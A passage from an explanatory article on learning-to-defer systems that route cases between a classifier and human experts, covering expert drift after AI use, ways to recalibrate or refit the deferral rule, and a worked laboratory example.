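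The other option is to ask readers for graded ratings and have the system apply the cutoff. Suppose the classifier gives a case a score of 0.15. A yes or no from the lenient reader is right 82% of the time, which is worse than the classifier's 85%. If the same reader gives a rating and the system applies the best cutoff for that score, the answer is right 91% of the time. The system can use a stricter cutoff when the classifier's score is low and a more lenient one when it is high, which a reader with one fixed criterion cannot do. The calculation assumes that the reader's errors are independent of the classifier's.

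A reader who starts rating every image higher has shifted in the same way as one who starts saying yes more often, so the system needs a new cutoff. Finding that cutoff requires fresh cases with known answers, but the reader doesn't have to change any habits.

In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to numerical answers. They give the example of a weather model that follows daily temperature changes well but always forecasts too high. Its answers may be worth their price only after the bias is subtracted. Their algorithm learns a correction for each expert while also learning which experts to pay for. On four test streams, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

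A bare yes or no can't be adjusted like this, because a system can only accept it, ignore it or reverse it. Montreuil and colleagues also assume that the true outcome becomes known after every case and that asking an expert does not change the expert's answer. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians did worse after a deferral message, which suggests that the second assumption may not hold for people.

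### Updating the expert's error rates

If the expert keeps the new criterion, or has lost skill evenly across cases, the hospital can re-estimate the expert's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) from answers given under the conditions of deferral, then recalculate the edges of the deferral region.

A network trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss does not store H and F, but an operator can still recalibrate it. If the network's share for "defer" is s, its estimate of the expert's accuracy is s/(1 − s). In the earlier example, a share of 0.47 gives 0.47/0.53, or about 0.89. The operator adds to this estimate the offset for the classifier's answer, then compares the result with the classifier's accuracy. Adjusting the estimate, rather than replacing it with a formula based on H and F, keeps what the network has learned about which images the expert finds hard.

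Edges estimated from small samples are imprecise. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, the 95% interval for the baseline reader's lower edge runs from about 0.06 to 0.19, which includes the correct edges for both changed readers. But if scores are evenly spread, sampling error of this size loses about one correct answer per 1,000 on average, compared with four for ignoring either change. Updating therefore helps after a change this large, but does slight harm if the expert has not changed.

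When an expert's skill declines uniformly, neither updating nor retraining the deferral model restores it, so the hospital may decide to defer to the expert less often or give the expert practice.

An analyst can check whether two numbers are enough by grouping the deferred cases by score and by features such as breast density, then comparing the expert's accuracy in each group with the straight line. If accuracy is clearly above the line in some groups and clearly below it in others, the change differs between cases and the rejector needs refitting.

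### Refitting the rejector

The previous section's example of a reader who lost skill only on denser breasts shows why a new rejector may be necessary. One band for all breasts gave about four fewer correct answers per 1,000 than separate bands. A criterion can also shift on only some cases, for instance if the AI raises more alerts on them. Suppose the baseline reader's criterion shifts to match the lenient reader's on denser breasts and stays the same on the others. The best single band then gives only about one fewer correct answer per 1,000 than separate bands, which may not justify refitting.

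The classifier can stay fixed during this repair. One method that Jitkrittum and colleagues study trains a separate model to predict the difference in correctness between the expert and the classifier on each case. The difference is 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the classifier is right and 0 otherwise. The system defers when the predicted difference exceeds the cost of an expert reading. Training this model requires recent answers from the changed expert on every kind of case, including some that the current rejector would not defer.

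With too little data, a new rejector may do worse than a simple rule. Yu and colleagues trained two rejectors on 707 days of river data with simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time. With one review counted as a loss of 1, the rejectors had losses of 1.05 and 1.31 per day. Deferring whenever the classifier's confidence was low gave a loss of 0.42, and never asking a reviewer gave 0.60. Yu and colleagues' own model for estimating errors ranked risky cases slightly better than confidence did, but its loss was still 0.57. Misses were penalized so heavily that the model had to accurately estimate risks near 1%, and its training data contained only about 100 errors.

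Using data from other experts reduces how much each one must supply. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, train a rejector on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small "context set" of cases, each with the expert's answer and the correct one. One version fine-tunes a model of a typical expert on the context set. Another gives the rejector a summary of the context set as an extra input, and can give more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also starts from a few past decisions, but uses them to predict how the expert would answer many other cases, and trains the deferral model on those predictions.

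A hospital could treat an expert who has changed as a new one and collect a fresh context set. Tailor and colleagues mention a radiologist in mental decline as a reason for such a system. But their method assumes that the experts in deployment come from the same population as those in training. If AI has made all the radiologists more lenient, the training population no longer represents them. A small context set may also fail to reveal a weakness confined to a rare kind of case, and the predictions of the expert's answers would then not reflect it.

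### Retraining the classifier as well

A refitted rejector can return cases to the classifier, but a classifier trained together with the old rejector may never have learned them.

A hospital can check for this without new expert answers. It can train a fresh classifier on its old labelled cases and compare it with the current one on the cases that the new rejector would return to the classifier. If the fresh classifier is clearly better, retraining both parts is worthwhile. If it is no better, these cases are hard for any classifier trained on those data, and retraining would take a lot of work for little gain.

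Retraining should come last because a new classifier can change the best band again, and if experts see its scores, their criterion may shift too.

### Rejectors that follow a changing expert

The repairs so far assume that the expert has changed and then stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick instead built a rejector that updates its model of the expert from case to case. It uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward through a sequence, to combine each image's features with whether the expert was right on the most recent deferred case. They compared it with a standard deferral model and with one that has a separate rejector for each position in the sequence.

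For CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, the simulated experts copied the accuracy curves of three real annotators. Mou and colleagues chose these three from the 18 of 2,571 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points during a session, so the drift is larger than usual. The table shows the accuracy of classifier and expert together.

| Simulated annotator | Standard model | Separate rejector for each step | Rejector with the expert's recent record |
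|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, then collapses | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Brief lapse, then recovers | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Improves, then declines | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

On the CheXpert chest X-rays, the version with the recent record scored 0.836, almost the same as the separate rejectors described earlier. With a drift pattern taken from an emergency department, the two drift-aware models scored 0.806 and 0.807, compared with 0.774 for the standard model.

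Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of drift in advance. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the expert's answers, accuracy on the photographs fell by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. When the expert's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three annotators, compared with 0.37, 0.03 and 0.05 without the drop.

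Feedback only partly made up for the unexpected drop. The rejector with the recent record still beat the standard model, but its lead shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for the first annotator and from 2.2 to 0.7 for the second. In another test, the sequence ran ten steps past those in training and the third annotator's accuracy fell by ten points. The rejector then did 1.6 points worse than the standard model. A lasting change caused by AI is more like these unexpected drops than like a daily pattern of tiredness, so such a rejector may still need refitting.

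Like the tweet simulation described earlier, these experiments don't test criterion shifts, because the simulated radiologist errs equally often on positive and negative cases. The record also contains only whether each answer was right, so it doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. A system meant to track the criterion should keep separate records for positive and negative cases.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a method that counts the cases it has already sent to the expert, because each one makes the expert more tired. The method learns when to save the expert for later cases while keeping the share of deferred cases within set limits. In the paper's simulations, the expert doesn't recover until the next session, and the AI affects the expert only through workload.

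*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* describes a bandit method, which learns only from the results of the actions it takes. It picks an action at random a small share of the time so that it keeps learning about all its options. The method has a guaranteed limit on how far its average loss can exceed that of the best single rule in hindsight, but halving that limit generally takes eight times as many cases. The method also needs feedback on whether its own answers were right, and hospitals often don't get this when the answer was no.

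### When a system defers too rarely to notice recovery

A deferral model usually learns about the expert only from deferred cases. If it defers less because the expert's skill has declined, it gets less of the evidence that would show a recovery. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest deferring some cases just to gather feedback.

The delay can be long. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases a year with the low scores described in the previous section. For the weaker reader, the right band defers about 250 of them, of which about 55 are positive. A check with an 80% chance of detecting a full recovery needs about 150 deferred positive cases, which would take the hospital almost three years to collect, even if it learned the truth about every case.

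It could shorten the wait to about 15 months by also sending the reader half of the cases inside the old band but outside the new one. While the reader is still weak, this would mean about 14 fewer correct answers a year. The loss is small because the reader and the classifier are almost equally likely to be right on these cases.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a version of the same problem. Their system must learn how reliable a language model is at each level of confidence, but it receives the correct answer only when it defers. If a few early results overstate the model's accuracy at one level, the system stops deferring there and gets no more data to correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, which leads to more deferrals while evidence is scarce.

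Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so their method can't detect a change in an expert. To learn about an expert, a system has to estimate the expert's accuracy generously while evidence is scarce. Montreuil and colleagues do this by favouring experts who could still turn out to be good once the system has learned to correct them.

### When the repair changes the expert again

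A new deferral rule changes the mix of cases the expert sees, which can shift the expert's criterion again. In the same low-prevalence example, adjusting the band for the lenient reader raises prevalence among deferred cases from about 16% to 22%. The best criterion for these cases is 0.19 lower than before, so a reader who responds to the new mix will become even more lenient.

If the hospital then updates the band again, the reader gets an even richer mix. If the reader follows the formula exactly after each update, the criterion eventually settles at −0.52 and the band's lower edge at 0.24. The share of cases deferred falls from 11% originally to 2.6% after the first update and finally to 0.6%. Each update is correct for the reader as last measured, but together they almost end deferral. Real readers may respond more weakly, or in the opposite direction, as Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy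 sorters did, so the hospital should measure the criterion again after each change of rule.

### Predicting the response to a new policy

Measuring again after every change is slow, so it would be useful to predict how people will respond instead. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) propose a way to do this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They estimate a function V(x), the probability that a person answers correctly after the AI reports a probability x that the answer is yes. This is a version of the straight line above for aided answers, but it can take any shape. The system should defer when V(x) is at least as high as the AI's own accuracy, which is the larger of x and 1 − x.

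They call V a sufficient statistic because the designer needs no other information about how people think, provided people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI conveys, and not on the wording or the rule that decides which cases they see. This assumption can hold even if people underweight the AI or make less effort when it is confident, but it usually fails if people and the AI rely on overlapping evidence.

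Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. First, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements with the help of an estimate from the language model GPT-4o. When the AI reported 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they would have done better to copy it. The best policy was to let the AI decide when its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69 and to defer the rest. The researchers then tried five policies on new participants:

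| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

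All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The usual method, which predicts aided accuracy from unaided answers, would have given 61% accuracy for cases the AI rated "probably false", but people were right about 73% of the time. This supports measuring experts under the conditions in which they will work.

The assumption failed where the error was largest. People without AI did better there than predicted, probably because the statements that the AI was sure about were also somewhat easier for people. This overlap in difficulty may be greater when a radiologist and an AI read the same scan.

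The experiment tested short-term responses, since the median participant finished the first stage in 44 minutes, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers. If months of work with an AI change an expert's criterion or skill, V also changes and must be re-estimated. A hospital could use V to choose between new policies for its experts as they are now, but not to predict how they will change over a year.

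### Matching the repair to the measurements

The table applies only if the analyst has already ruled out a change in the cases themselves. The numbers of test cases are based on changes as large as those in the running example.

| What the measurements show | Repair to try | Data needed | Sign that it is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion moved on all kinds of case, and the new one suits the work badly | Instruct the expert, or collect ratings and set the cutoff centrally | About 120 positive and 120 negative test cases per period | The criterion drifts back, or ratings change their meaning |
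| Criterion moved on all kinds of case, and the expert will keep it | Update H and F, or set two offsets | The same, under the conditions of deferral | Accuracy departs from the line for some kinds of case |
| Sensitivity fell about equally on all kinds of case | Update H and F, and consider deferring less | About 260 of each kind per period | The same |
| Either changed on only some kinds of case | Refit the rejector and keep the classifier | Recent answers on every kind of case, including some not normally deferred | The classifier does badly on cases it gets back |
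| A fresh classifier does much better on those cases | Retrain both | Labelled cases for the classifier and recent expert answers for the rejector | The expert's rates change again with the new scores |
| Performance follows a regular pattern within sessions | Use a rejector that takes account of time or workload | Timed answers from many sessions | The expert departs from the usual pattern |
| Too few deferred answers to tell | Defer a random share of extra cases | Depends on prevalence and the size of the change | The estimates remain too uncertain to act on |

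### From test results to a repair

Suppose a laboratory uses a deferral model to sort images of blood cells into suspicious and harmless. An earlier filter removes the obvious cells, so the classifier's scores are evenly spread and about half the remaining cells are suspicious. The laboratory considers missing a suspicious cell and flagging a harmless one equally bad. A technician judges the same 400 test images before the system is introduced and again a year later. Both times, the technician sees the usual deferral message but not the AI's prediction.

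Hits rise from 160 to 172 out of 200, and false alarms rise from 20 to 42 out of 200. By the formulas, c falls from 0.22 to −0.14 and d' falls from 2.12 to 1.89. The 95% interval for the change in c runs from −0.57 to −0.14, so the technician has become more lenient. For d' it runs from −0.66 to 0.19, which could mean a substantial loss of skill or none. (Using the same images twice probably makes the true intervals somewhat narrower.)

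Next, the analyst checks whether the change depends on the kind of cell. Half the images have a light stain and half a dark one, with 100 suspicious and 100 harmless cells in each group.

| Stain | Hits, before and after | False alarms, before and after | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 82, 89 | 9, 19 | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| Dark | 78, 83 | 11, 23 | −0.31 | −0.33 |

The criterion fell by about the same amount in both groups. The changes in d' differ by 0.15, which could easily be chance with so few images. These results don't justify refitting the rejector, although there could still be a small difference between the stains.

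The analyst then calculates how many more correct answers per 1,000 cells each repair would give than the classifier alone, assuming that the measured rates are exact and that the technician's errors are independent of the classifier's.

| Repair | Band of deferred scores | Correct answers gained per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 to 0.82 | 102 |
| Best single threshold | 0.15 to 0.79 | 103 |
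| Technician returns to the old criterion, and the band is adjusted to match | 0.14 to 0.79 | 105 |
| New H and F | 0.20 to 0.85 | 106 |
| Same band, with ratings and a central cutoff for each score | 0.20 to 0.85 | 120 |

Telling the technician to be stricter has no advantage over updating H and F, because a nearly neutral criterion suits a list in which half the cells are suspicious. The laboratory therefore immediately enters the new rates, H of 0.86 and F of 0.21, and starts collecting ratings. The ratings should bring a larger gain, but a trial is needed to show that the technician uses the scale consistently.

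With the new band, the share of suspicious cells among those deferred rises from 46% to 52%. This lowers the technician's best criterion by about 0.12, so the laboratory schedules another test once the technician has had time to work with the new mix. Until then, it defers a small random share of cells outside the band so that it can detect a later change in the technician's skill.
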